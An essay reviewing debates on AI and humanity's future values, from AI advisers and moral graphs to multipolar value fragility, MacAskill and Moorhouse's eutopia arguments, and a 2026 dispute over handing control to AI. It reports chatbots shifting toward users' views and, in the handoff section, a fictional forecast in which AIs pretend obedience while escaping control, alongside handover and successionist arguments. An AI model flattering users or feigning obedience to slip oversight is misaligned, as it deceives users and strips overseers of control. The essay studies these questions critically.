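Suppose people in 1800 had consulted AI advisers trained on the writing of their day. An adviser that held firmly to prevailing opinion would have told every young abolitionist that slavery was normal and perhaps necessary. Given to a whole population, such advice might have delayed abolition by decades. An adviser that adopted its users' views would have changed its answers as they changed their minds, but it would have supported wars of conquest just as readily if those became popular.

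Current models can shift easily towards a user's position. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and chatbots debated from opposing positions. Compared with a group that only read statements, people moved by 0.12 points on the rating scale, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbots moved by 1.2 points towards the other side. A model that gives way like this may tell both sides of a dispute that they are right, but it will not stop anyone's opinions from changing.

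Following users becomes more dangerous when the model has already influenced them. Suppose a model nudges its users slightly towards personal ambition. Its developer then trains the next model on what those users now choose, treating their choices as independent evidence of what people want. If each new model moves people by a tenth of a point and the next starts from the shifted values, ten models will move them by a full point, although no single model had a noticeable effect. The basic DeepMind model cannot produce this loop because its assistants only store their users' values and add none of their own, which is partly why rapid learning looks so safe in it.

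A developer could combine the two approaches, with a model that stays firm on cruelty and fraud but follows its users on manners and taste. It would be hard to decide which issues belong in which group, and many people in 1800 would have wrongly left slavery to the users. To do better than guess, a model would need some way to tell moral improvement from moral decline.

### Recording people's reasons

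Edelman and colleagues argue that the usual ways of describing values to a machine leave out important information. A list of preferences records that someone ranks one thing above another but not why, so it cannot distinguish the abolition of slavery from a change of taste, or an addict's craving from a considered choice. Written principles can be too vague to settle particular cases. Words such as "helpful" do not determine whether a model should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. People asked to state their values also often answer with political slogans.

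They propose "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for, how it relates to other values and when one improves on another. A new value might correct an error or omission in an old one, or reconcile two that conflict. For example, respect for the other person can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. A model with this information could accept changes supported by good reasons and resist others. "Full-stack" means that markets, companies and governments would have to respond to the same values, since an assistant that understood friendship would achieve little if its maker earned money only from engagement.

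Researchers have tried one version of this, called a moral graph. A chatbot asked Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up caring that the girl could consult mentors she trusted and connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another, and the resulting graph showed which values they considered wisest in that situation. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value was not judged wisest.

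This is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it shows only that people accepted the procedure, which may not have found better values. An AI also conducted the interviews, and may have led people towards the mild, thoughtful answers that chatbots tend to give. Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question how to reliably distinguish moral help from subtle manipulation. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples, and do not know whether moral graphs would work for larger, more diverse populations.

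Deciding what counts as a value is also difficult. One version of the proposal excludes wealth on the grounds that people want it only as a means to something else, but some people seem to want it for its own sake. Another part of the proposal would pay companies according to how much their customers flourish. This would require a measure of flourishing, and companies would then have a reason to raise the measure in the cheapest way, which could again cause the value collapse that the plan is meant to prevent.

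### One generation and its successors

Even a perfect moral graph would record the judgements of people alive today. The writer C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that each gain in humanity's power over nature gives some people power over others, and earlier generations power over later ones. If one generation learned to shape human nature itself, he thought, it would decide what all its descendants cared about. Those descendants might own wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have determined how they used them. Lewis called the few people who would make these choices "the conditioners".

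Carlsmith thinks today's AI developers, or whoever ends up controlling powerful AI, could come uncomfortably close to that position. A fair and democratic process would not remove the worry, because the participants would still be a tiny minority of everyone their choice affected.

Lewis thought such influence could be legitimate only if teachers were passing on an objective moral law that bound them too. He compared those teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and teachers without such a law to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Carlsmith replies that this would make a tyrant of every parent who does not believe in an objective moral law, since a small child has no settled values to respect. He also denies that one generation's influence must reduce the next one's freedom. If you could choose which of two people would be born, and picked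 the one who would love joy rather than paperclips, that person would be as free as anyone else, and you would not have overruled anyone's existing values.

To judge a change to the values of someone who already exists, Carlsmith considers whether the person takes part willingly, can opt out and understands what they are getting into, as well as how the change happens. A moral argument is acceptable where direct interference with the brain is not, even if both lead to the same belief. An adult who asks a chatbot to challenge their views could meet these conditions. The participants whose chatbot had a hidden task did not know enough to meet them. The case of children who grow up with an assistant is harder to judge, because the assistant helps form the values they would use to decide whether to accept its influence.

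Carlsmith wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any permanent choice about future values. But he sees no special merit in refusing to influence those values at all, since that leaves them to chance or to other people. A company that declined to choose principles for its assistant would still shape its users, through whatever the assistant had learned from its training data and whatever kept customers coming back.

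## A future divided among many value systems

Power could stay divided among people and machines with different values, each shaping part of the world, so that no single person, company or machine chooses the values of the future. That would be reassuring if some of them had the right values, but it is less clear what diversity would achieve if all of them were slightly wrong.

### Many powers with slightly wrong values

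*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) discusses multipolar value fragility, the claim that many agents with slightly wrong values would leave as little of worth as one such agent would. For example, if one machine wants paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks, dividing the universe among them would produce a mixture of the three, with as little worth as paperclips alone. Or the agents might bargain until they behaved like a single agent with one combined goal, which would also be slightly wrong.

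People often find fragility less plausible with many powers than under one ruler, and Carlsmith looks for a good reason. With many powers, one of them is more likely to share your values, but an exact match is still unlikely. Rivals might stop each other from optimising to extremes, but he cannot think of a convincing example, and an agent with fewer options will still choose whichever it values most. Agents that constantly interact might also produce something healthier than any would alone, as in an ecosystem. He thinks this idea deserves more work, but does not yet see why the result would be better by your standards in particular.

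One reader, Owen Cotton-Barratt, replied that nobody corrects a lone ruler whose values are slightly wrong, and that many human values concern treating others well, which agents that depend on each other reward. Another, Barnett, gave the example of an entirely selfish person. The rest of the world has different values and billions of times as much power, yet it lets this person keep some freedom and a tiny share of the world's resources. Barnett hopes that powerful AIs would treat humans the same way.

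Barnett's example shows that people can do well among stronger neighbours who do not share their values. But those neighbours show restraint partly because of laws and norms that developed among people who needed each other, and machines might not need people.

Diversity more clearly helps in the small world where x units of discovery and y units of friendship are worth √(xy). In the table, many machines, each wanting only one thing, get equal shares of that world's 100 units of resources.

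| What the machines want | Discovery and friendship | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Half want discovery, half want friendship | 50 and 50 | 50 |
| 90% want discovery, 10% want friendship | 90 and 10 | 30 |
| 99% want discovery, 1% want friendship | 99 and 1 | 9.9 |
| All want discovery | 100 and 0 | 0 |
| All want office supplies | 0 and 0 | 0 |

None of these machines would rule well alone, but the even mixture produces the best possible world because each half supplies what the other leaves out. This works only if the machines leave out different things and if friendship in one place can make up for its absence in another. If a good life needs both friendship and discovery, a world where half the people have only discoveries and the other half have only friends is worth nothing.

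*What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts something like the last row. It argues that having a thousand AIs with a thousand strange aims would not help, because people would flourish only if at least some of the AIs wanted them to. If developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might secure a tenth of the universe, but the supplement considers even that far beyond current methods. Language models do absorb much of what people value, which makes the supplement seem too pessimistic about how much of it AIs would leave out. But this does not show how much of it AIs would need to include for people to flourish.

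### Common-sense utopia

In *No Easy Eutopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a great deal has to go right. It is the first of two essays they published in 2025 with Forethought, a research organisation. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live very happy lives and can do almost anything that does not harm others. Groups bargain instead of fighting, science advances safely, nature recovers and animals hardly suffer.

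They measure how good this is by comparing it with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of that best future and a 50% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least that much. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, they compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They conclude that their strong intuition in favour of the guarantee is mistaken. They add that someone could think the gamble better and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

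Their reason is that a common-sense utopia could have a flaw that removes most of its potential value without making anyone in it unhappy. For example, it might be too small. If more good lives make the world better, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times as much as one solar system full of them.

A society divided among many value systems might also mistreat digital minds, which could greatly outnumber biological people. If the law treated them as software, their owners could give them far worse lives than they might have had. If the law instead gave each of them a vote, they could soon control society, and anything distinctive about human values might disappear.

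People could also be wrong about whether pleasure is all that matters. If it is, a civilisation devoted to friendship and achievement wastes most of its resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such losses are normal, because people with many different moral views can already point to one today. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and anyone who cares much about animals to the tens of billions in factory farms. These examples are good evidence that no future will satisfy everyone, but weaker evidence that so much value is really missing, since the views conflict and cannot all be right.

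### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to explain how one flaw could do so much damage. They treat the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is then (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and about 1.6% of futures are at least half as good as that. Elsewhere the essay sets the best feasible future at the stricter 99.99th percentile. That future scores about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures are at least half as good.

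The other assumptions matter far more than the percentile. The table keeps the stricter definition and changes one assumption at a time.

| How the five factors work | Average value | Best feasible future | Futures at least half as good as the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, but all five always equal | 0.17 | almost 1 | 13% |
| Independent and multiplied, but never below 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 95% |
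| Independent and averaged | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

The low share of mostly-great futures depends heavily on the assumption that a society's scores on different issues are independent. A society careful enough to treat digital minds well may also be more likely to think hard about population size and the use of space, so its scores would tend to rise together. Perfect correlation raises the share of mostly-great futures about twentyfold, but they remain a minority.

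Setting a minimum score for each factor has an even larger effect. If wealth and freedom reliably brought every factor to at least 0.8, nearly all futures would be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill would answer that wealth does not guarantee a minimum for the flaws they describe, since a rich society can be entirely wrong about digital minds. This seems right for some of the factors, but then the pessimism comes from their list of possible flaws, and the multiplication only shows how those flaws would combine.

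The model also excludes futures worse than extinction, because no product of positive numbers is negative. A civilisation that spread suffering wildlife across the galaxy, or kept trillions of digital minds in misery, could easily be worse than nothing, and would become worse as it grew. Allowing negative scores would not fix the model, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains both essays, MacAskill (2025) takes such outcomes seriously but mostly sets them aside to focus on making good futures better. The omission matters for policy because, if the future might be terrible, helping civilisation to spread before it has sorted out its values could do harm.

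### Views that are hard to please

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that does not depend on the model. They call a moral view easygoing if many likely futures would be mostly great by its standards, and fussy if very few would. They then ask how value grows with resources.

On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The resources would also have to go to the right things, because the best uses may be far better than the rest. In one survey the essay cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

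Even a view that sets an upper limit on value may be hard to satisfy if it counts good and bad things separately. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star takes us halfway to the greatest possible good. By the same measure, one star's worth of suffering takes us halfway to the greatest possible bad. A civilisation around all 10²² reachable stars would then lose half its value if it contained one star's worth of suffering.

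The exception is a view that subtracts the bad from the good and then applies a fairly low limit to the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is easygoing but find it implausible. It implies that if a million galaxies of suffering exactly balanced the good in the universe, adding one utopia around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

That result is odd, but so is the claim that one bad star could cancel half the value of 10²² good ones. Someone who thinks a common-sense utopia is close to ideal could reasonably reject both and conclude that nobody has yet written down the right formula. The argument is much stronger against people who already accept a linear view.

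### Why reflection may not bring agreement

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In the second essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask whether people would come to agree on what is good and then pursue it.

People may agree less than they seem to today, because the health, wealth and freedom that everyone wants are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will spend resources on what they want for its own sake, and they differ more about that. Social pressure also hides disagreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

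People have also done very little moral reflection so far, which may be why their values still seem close. More reflection could make them diverge, just as a small difference in direction separates two walkers more after 100 miles than after ten metres. Superintelligent advisers would let everyone reflect much more. They could correct the factual mistakes behind many moral disputes, but users might choose advisers that share their worldview, as politicians do, or ignore advice they found alien. For example, someone who suspected that endless reflection would forbid spending money on a partner's birthday might still buy a present.

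Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the nature of morality would lead people to agree. If there are objective moral facts, they may be so strange that people who learn them do not care, or so demanding that people avoid learning them. If there are none, nothing leads different people to the same answer. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences, many of which no one has ever had, produce the most happiness for the resources used.

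Wealth might make people more generous, since a person with a thousand mansions gains little from another. But billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the around $800 billion that their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants may also have no limit, such as a wish for ever more copies of oneself.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful about moral progress. In *Liberalism Forever*, they reply that avoiding moral truths puts people at a disadvantage. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die without followers, but if he preaches to everybody, others may change his mind. If open argument tends towards the truth, the truth should win in the long run. That condition is demanding, because the ideas that spread best may simply be the most appealing. A group that owned a distant galaxy and could defend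 it might also lose very little by isolating itself.

### Trade between value systems

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade, which does not require everyone to agree. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want the greatest possible total happiness, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. On a smaller scale, someone who hates litter might agree to recycle if a keen recycler stops littering, and both would think the world had improved.

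*Stratified Utopia* describes a similar division, in which nearby resources serve ordinary human values and distant ones serve more exotic values. The essay puts the chance of something like this at about 5%. When the division took place, the holders of the two kinds of values would need to have comparable influence and still want different resources. The division would then have to last.

Trade can secure most of what is valuable only if at least some people with power have roughly the right values and are willing to devote most of their resources to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider cases in which such people are as few as one in a million. The parties also need contracts they can rely on, which advanced AI might provide. Power must not be too concentrated, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. The rules must also protect minorities, since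 a majority could otherwise ban something it cared little about but others valued enormously.

The hardest condition to meet is that the parties want compatible things. Two groups that both want as much of the universe as possible, for different purposes, have little to exchange. They might find a use of resources that pleases both, such as creating beings who are both blissful and wise, but the best compromise can at most double what each group gets from an equal split. Similar values do not necessarily make trade easier. For example, worshippers of two rival gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

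Goldstein and Salib object that this argument treats the amount of resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in engines and another in computers, and both would gain by expanding sooner, because every year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach. This is a good reply to the claim that such groups could not trade at all, but it is weaker support for the view that trade would lead to the best feasible future. If people with the right values own 1% of the resources, better engines may still leave them with about 1% of a larger total.

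Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes another way for groups with boundless wants to gain from trade. For example, a million people might each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with copies of themselves, which only they value, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much. Acting alone, each person would choose copies and get one unit of value. If they all chose civilisations, each would get a thousandth of a unit from each of the million galaxies, or 1,000 units in total.

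Anyone can gain by cheating, however. A person who fills one galaxy with copies while the others keep the bargain gets about 1,001 units instead of 1,000. If everyone does the same, each person ends up with one unit. Voluntary contracts do not easily solve the problem, even with excellent technology, so the essay favours a government that can tax everyone to pay for what they all value. The bargain would not be worth making with fewer than a thousand owners, which is an unusually direct argument for spreading power widely, provided people can still act together.

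It also makes the content of shared values more important than their strength. Nearly selfish people could build a wonderful universe if they all cared slightly about flourishing, or a terrible one if they all had a mild taste for cruelty.

### Threats

People who can bargain can also threaten. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob hands over his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world is worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed. Unlike a trade, which leaves both sides better off, a threat gives Alice a reason to create something only because Bob hates it.

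Even a few carried-out threats could do great damage if bad things outweigh good ones. MacAskill roughly estimates that suffering should count four to ten times as much as happiness. If suffering takes the same resources to produce as happiness, and all other resources go to good uses, then carrying out threats with 1% of resources would cancel 4% to 10% of the possible value. If threats took 10% of resources, the total would fall to half of what was possible if suffering counts four times as much, and below zero if it counts ten times as much.

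Threats that nobody carries out can also be harmful. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to more ruthless people. A legal system could forbid extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all sides would agree to one or that it would last. They admit they have not studied threats closely. Researchers publish little on the subject, partly because spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

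A future divided among many value systems could be worse than rule by one slightly mistaken power, mainly because rivals might make others suffer to gain leverage over each other. A paperclip maximiser with no rivals has no reason to do this.

### An estimate of 5 to 10%

MacAskill once thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments about trade and agreement raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

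The estimate is a judgement, not the result of a calculation in the essays. In the five-factor model, the average future happens to be worth about 5% of the best feasible one, but this does not independently support the estimate, because the number of factors is arbitrary. With ten factors, the average future would be worth 0.1%.

An average of 5% to 10% could mean a small chance of an excellent future and otherwise almost nothing, or it could mean that good values are certain to control a small share of the universe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against expecting an all-or-nothing outcome, partly because different groups may divide the resources between them. In that case, a modest increase in the share that goes to good uses would be worth having, even if most of the universe went to waste.

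MacAskill uses the estimate to compare two goals. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of its potential. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making every surviving future ideal would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%. The second gain is 36 times as large, but this compares only the most that each goal could add. MacAskill accepts that improving the long-run future is probably harder than preventing a catastrophe, and nobody knows by how much.

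### A target or one step at a time

If the best futures are so hard to reach, aiming for them may be unwise. Goldstein and Salib compare two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20% chance of producing a future worth 50% of the maximum. In the second, markets and democracy continue and are certain to produce a future worth 45%. Only the first offers any chance of a mostly-great future, but its expected value is 10%, compared with 45% for the second. Goldstein and Salib would keep liberal institutions even if these could achieve only 15%.

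The example is a good reason not to treat "mostly great" as a goal in itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not treat it as one, since they say moving from 10% to 20% of the best possible value is worth as much as moving from 45% to 55%. MacAskill also thinks committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, he notes that past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. He wants society to reach a state he calls viatopia, in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish and people can still change direction.

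That is close to what Goldstein and Salib want from liberal democracy. The remaining disagreement is whether ordinary institutions would detect the flaws that matter. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters do not have to know the best policy, because they can see when things are going badly and remove the government. This has worked when those who suffered could protest, strike or vote. It is less likely to work for digital servants designed to be content, or for people who will never exist because a society chose to stay small.

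Some mistakes may also be hard to reverse. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first wave of space settlement could claim nearly all the resources civilisation will ever have. Goldstein and Salib reply that first owners rarely keep their dominance. For example, neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel controls its world market today, because trade and competition moved their assets to people who could use them better. But markets move resources to whoever will pay the most, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that their case equates welfare with satisfied preferences. If friendship or beauty has value beyond what people will pay for it, a perfectly efficient market in space could still leave out most of that value.

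## Handing the future to AI on purpose

People could also deliberately give AI control of the future. They might hand important decisions to AI that shares human values because they expect it to serve those values better than they can. Or they might accept AI as a successor with values of its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Scott Alexander defines *handoverism* as the view that aligned AI may serve people best if it is in control, and *successionism* as the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at their expense. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

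If people's lives got worse by their own standards after AI took charge, a handoverist would say the plan had failed, while a successionist might say it had worked. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from Vox that describes successionists as seeing AI as humanity's rightful heir and thinking it wrong even to align AI with human values. Torres objects that the label obscures a more common view in Silicon Valley. Many people there, in Torres's account, reject AI successors but want "posthumans" to replace biological humans, and hope to become posthuman themselves by uploading their minds or merging with machines.

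### The dispute of November 2026

Handover became a public argument in the autumn of 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October and published an essay based on it, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November. He notes in the essay that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that the industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes more and more control of companies and governing bodies. He said people in the industry share a sense that this is inevitable, not a belief that it is good, and urged his audience to reject it.

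In *Scoop*, published by Axios a week after the essay, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

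Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps by standards derived from human values. But he has also said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

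Rival executives had already spoken against handover, without naming Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, as writing on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman of OpenAI said that if curing cancer meant losing all control and voice in the future, it was "a terrible sales pitch".

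Amodei answered Axios the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes his distinction between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would also slow or stop some automation, for example if it threatened severe job losses. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

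The report and the denial can both be true, because Amodei spoke for himself and the report's main claim was about some of his employees. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Williams also thinks other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

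Amodei's distinction is clear for cars but much less clear for the work of a state. Setting interest rates, deciding who qualifies for disability benefits and drafting laws are all tasks, but a country that automated them all would have automated most of its government. AI research raises the same difficulty. Amodei said it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but, as The Straits Times points out, he did not say where the line should be. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

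Others proposed firmer limits on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. On the same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. Burnham wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to report risks and incidents, and independent experts to check their work. Because he says "always", such an agreement would rule out a handover even if later generations voted for one.

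### The argument from better outcomes

The case for handing control to AI starts with safety. If self-driving cars caused a tenth as many deaths as human drivers, a country with 40,000 road deaths a year would lose 36,000 lives a year by keeping human drivers. Supporters apply the same reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention. According to Mills, they think it becomes irrational, or even unethical, to refuse to give AI control of such work once it is demonstrably better at it than any person.

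The argument also extends to government. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay in which Alexander considers a godlike AI that people have satisfied themselves is fully aligned. He would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity, and suggests asking it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

Human rule might also be much worse than a well-run democracy, as in the example of the ruling family with its obedient machines. *human takeover might be worse than ai takeover* describes today's AIs as humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind, qualities that many dictators lack. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that a system that behaves kindly as a supervised assistant would also behave kindly as a ruler.

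Some people favour handover only because they see no alternative. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could not see where else humanity would go once it had superintelligence. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that avoiding deference to AI will become increasingly uncompetitive, and that human control will eventually become infeasible. It recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Mowshowitz knows of only one plan better than handover, which is not to build superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who hopes that monitoring and aligned AIs could keep dangerous ones in check. But this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

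These arguments concern necessity and do not show that the result would be good. If competition forces every country to hand over its decisions, a "voluntary" handover is hard to distinguish from the unchosen loss of influence that Kulveit and his colleagues fear. The argument is also weaker if governments can slow the competition, as Burnham and Altman both hope.

The comparison with cars has its own weakness, because nobody can use repeated trials to measure the safety of letting an AI run a civilisation. Engineers can measure a car's safety over millions of trips, a crash harms only the people nearby, and a manufacturer can recall a faulty model. Governing also raises moral questions that safety statistics can't settle, such as how much animal welfare should count against human welfare. An AI told to arrange the world as it saw fit would have to be good at moral philosophy, and people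 have no agreed way to check its answers. Human societies have a record of some slow moral progress, but that record may stop being useful if people come to do their moral thinking through AI advisers.

### Self-determination as a value in itself

Most adults would want to choose their own career and spouse even if their parents could choose better ones, because they value the choice itself as well as its results. According to the argument from outcomes, however, human decision-making is valuable only for its results, so people lose nothing when a better decision-maker takes over. Amodei also seems to value human choice for its own sake, since he compares rule by AI with autocracy and says that greater efficiency would not justify either.

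*The technology of liberalism* distinguishes a moral outlook concerned with the best outcomes from one concerned with respecting people's boundaries, and notes that many great moral advances fit both. Abolishing slavery, for example, relieved enormous suffering and ended the ownership of one person by another. A benevolent AI ruler is unusual because it might end war and disease while overruling everyone, so the two outlooks can disagree about it completely.

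There is a little evidence about what the public would prefer. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions an unnamed recent poll in which a large majority rejected a blissful, carefree life as well-cared-for pets while AI did nearly all the work and made nearly all the decisions. The word "pets" makes refusal more likely, and the question combines the loss of work with the loss of control, so someone who rejected that life might still welcome an AI health minister.

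Teslo also worries about daily life. She sees almost no satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another if AI did the work and set the direction, and she suspects that even personal relationships would suffer. This worry is separate from the complaint about voting, since people could keep their parliament and still have nothing to offer that others needed.

Someone can accept that self-determination is valuable in itself and still support handing control to AI, because they value other things too. A parent may care about making their own choices but care more about their child's survival. How much self-determination people would lose also depends on what the AI controls. An AI that only prevented wars and murders would take away far less than one that arranged the whole world. An individual voter in a large country already has almost no influence on its foreign policy,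 though the usual reply is that voters still govern themselves collectively.

Permanently handing power to AI would not fully respect self-determination, even if everyone freely chose it. John Stuart Mill argued that the reason for respecting a person's free choices does not extend to selling himself into slavery, because that choice ends all the others. The comparison is harsh on a kind ruler, but the same problem applies because people who choose a permanent ruler cannot change their minds later, as they could with an adviser.

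### Who could agree to it

Even a beneficial handover would need someone with the authority to make it. Teslo finds it hard to see how most of humanity would consent, or what democracy would mean afterwards. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, goes further, arguing that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with what Anthropic and its rivals are doing, because nobody voted to build machines that replace people and nobody would if asked. Lovely is right that nobody voted for this, but the claim that nobody would is a prediction. Williams does agree that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public.

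Opinion seems to be different among the people who could hand the future to AI. Parekh reports that Teslo estimates 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. This is a rough impression from Teslo's conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) worries about a smaller group, utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Even if their moral theory were correct, they would be risking other people's lives on it.

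A worldwide vote would be much more legitimate than a decision by one company, but a narrow majority could still end the influence of everyone who voted against the handover, and of children too young to vote or not yet born. Ordinary elections also impose the majority's choice on the losing side, which puts up with it partly because there will be another election.

### A decision that people could not undo

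A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether people can change their minds after handing government to AI. Suppose that human government achieves 60% of what is possible and good AI government would achieve 95%. Handing over has the higher expected value only if the AI is likely enough to be good, and the table gives the minimum probability.

| If the AI turns out to be bad | What people are left with | Handover is worth it if the chance of a good AI is above |
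|---|---|---|
| They can never take control back | 0% | 63% |
| They take it back after great damage | 30% | 46% |
| They take it back quickly | 59% | 3% |

People therefore need little evidence to try a reversible arrangement but a great deal to make a permanent one. For a permanent handover, 63% is still too low a standard because it ignores the option of handing over later. If the chance of a good AI is 90% today, a permanent handover has an expected value of 85.5%. If more research could raise that chance to 99%, waiting for it would have an expected value of 94%, minus the harm caused by the delay. That harm would have to exceed 8.5 points to make immediate handover the better choice. There would be some harm, since people would die of diseases that a good AI could have cured.

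People may lose the ability to stop AIs before anyone announces a handover. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes a decision-handoff, when AIs in practice make all the important decisions, from a trust-handoff, after which people depend on the AIs' good intentions because they can no longer stop them. The trust-handoff will probably come first, possibly by a long time. In AI 2027, a fictional forecast, the AIs pass the point of no return around September 2027 but keep pretending to be obedient. Officials in such a world might debate for months whether to hand over power without realising they had already lost it.

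Burnham's rule resembles value lock-in because it would also bind later generations if they kept to it. But keeping control too long is a less serious mistake than giving it up too early, since people can still hand it over later but may be unable to get it back.

### Hanson's objection

Everything so far assumes that people want AI to serve human values. Successionists question that assumption, and one of the best arguments on their side does not require loving machines. Robin Hanson makes it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

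In Hanson's paraphrase, the book argues that a mind's training is a poor guide to what it will want once its circumstances change. Evolution favoured humans who ate energy-rich food and had children, yet humans invented sucralose and contraception. A powerful AI would likewise come to want strange things and would kill people to get them. It also probably wouldn't feel joy or embody anything else of value, because minds that do are rare.

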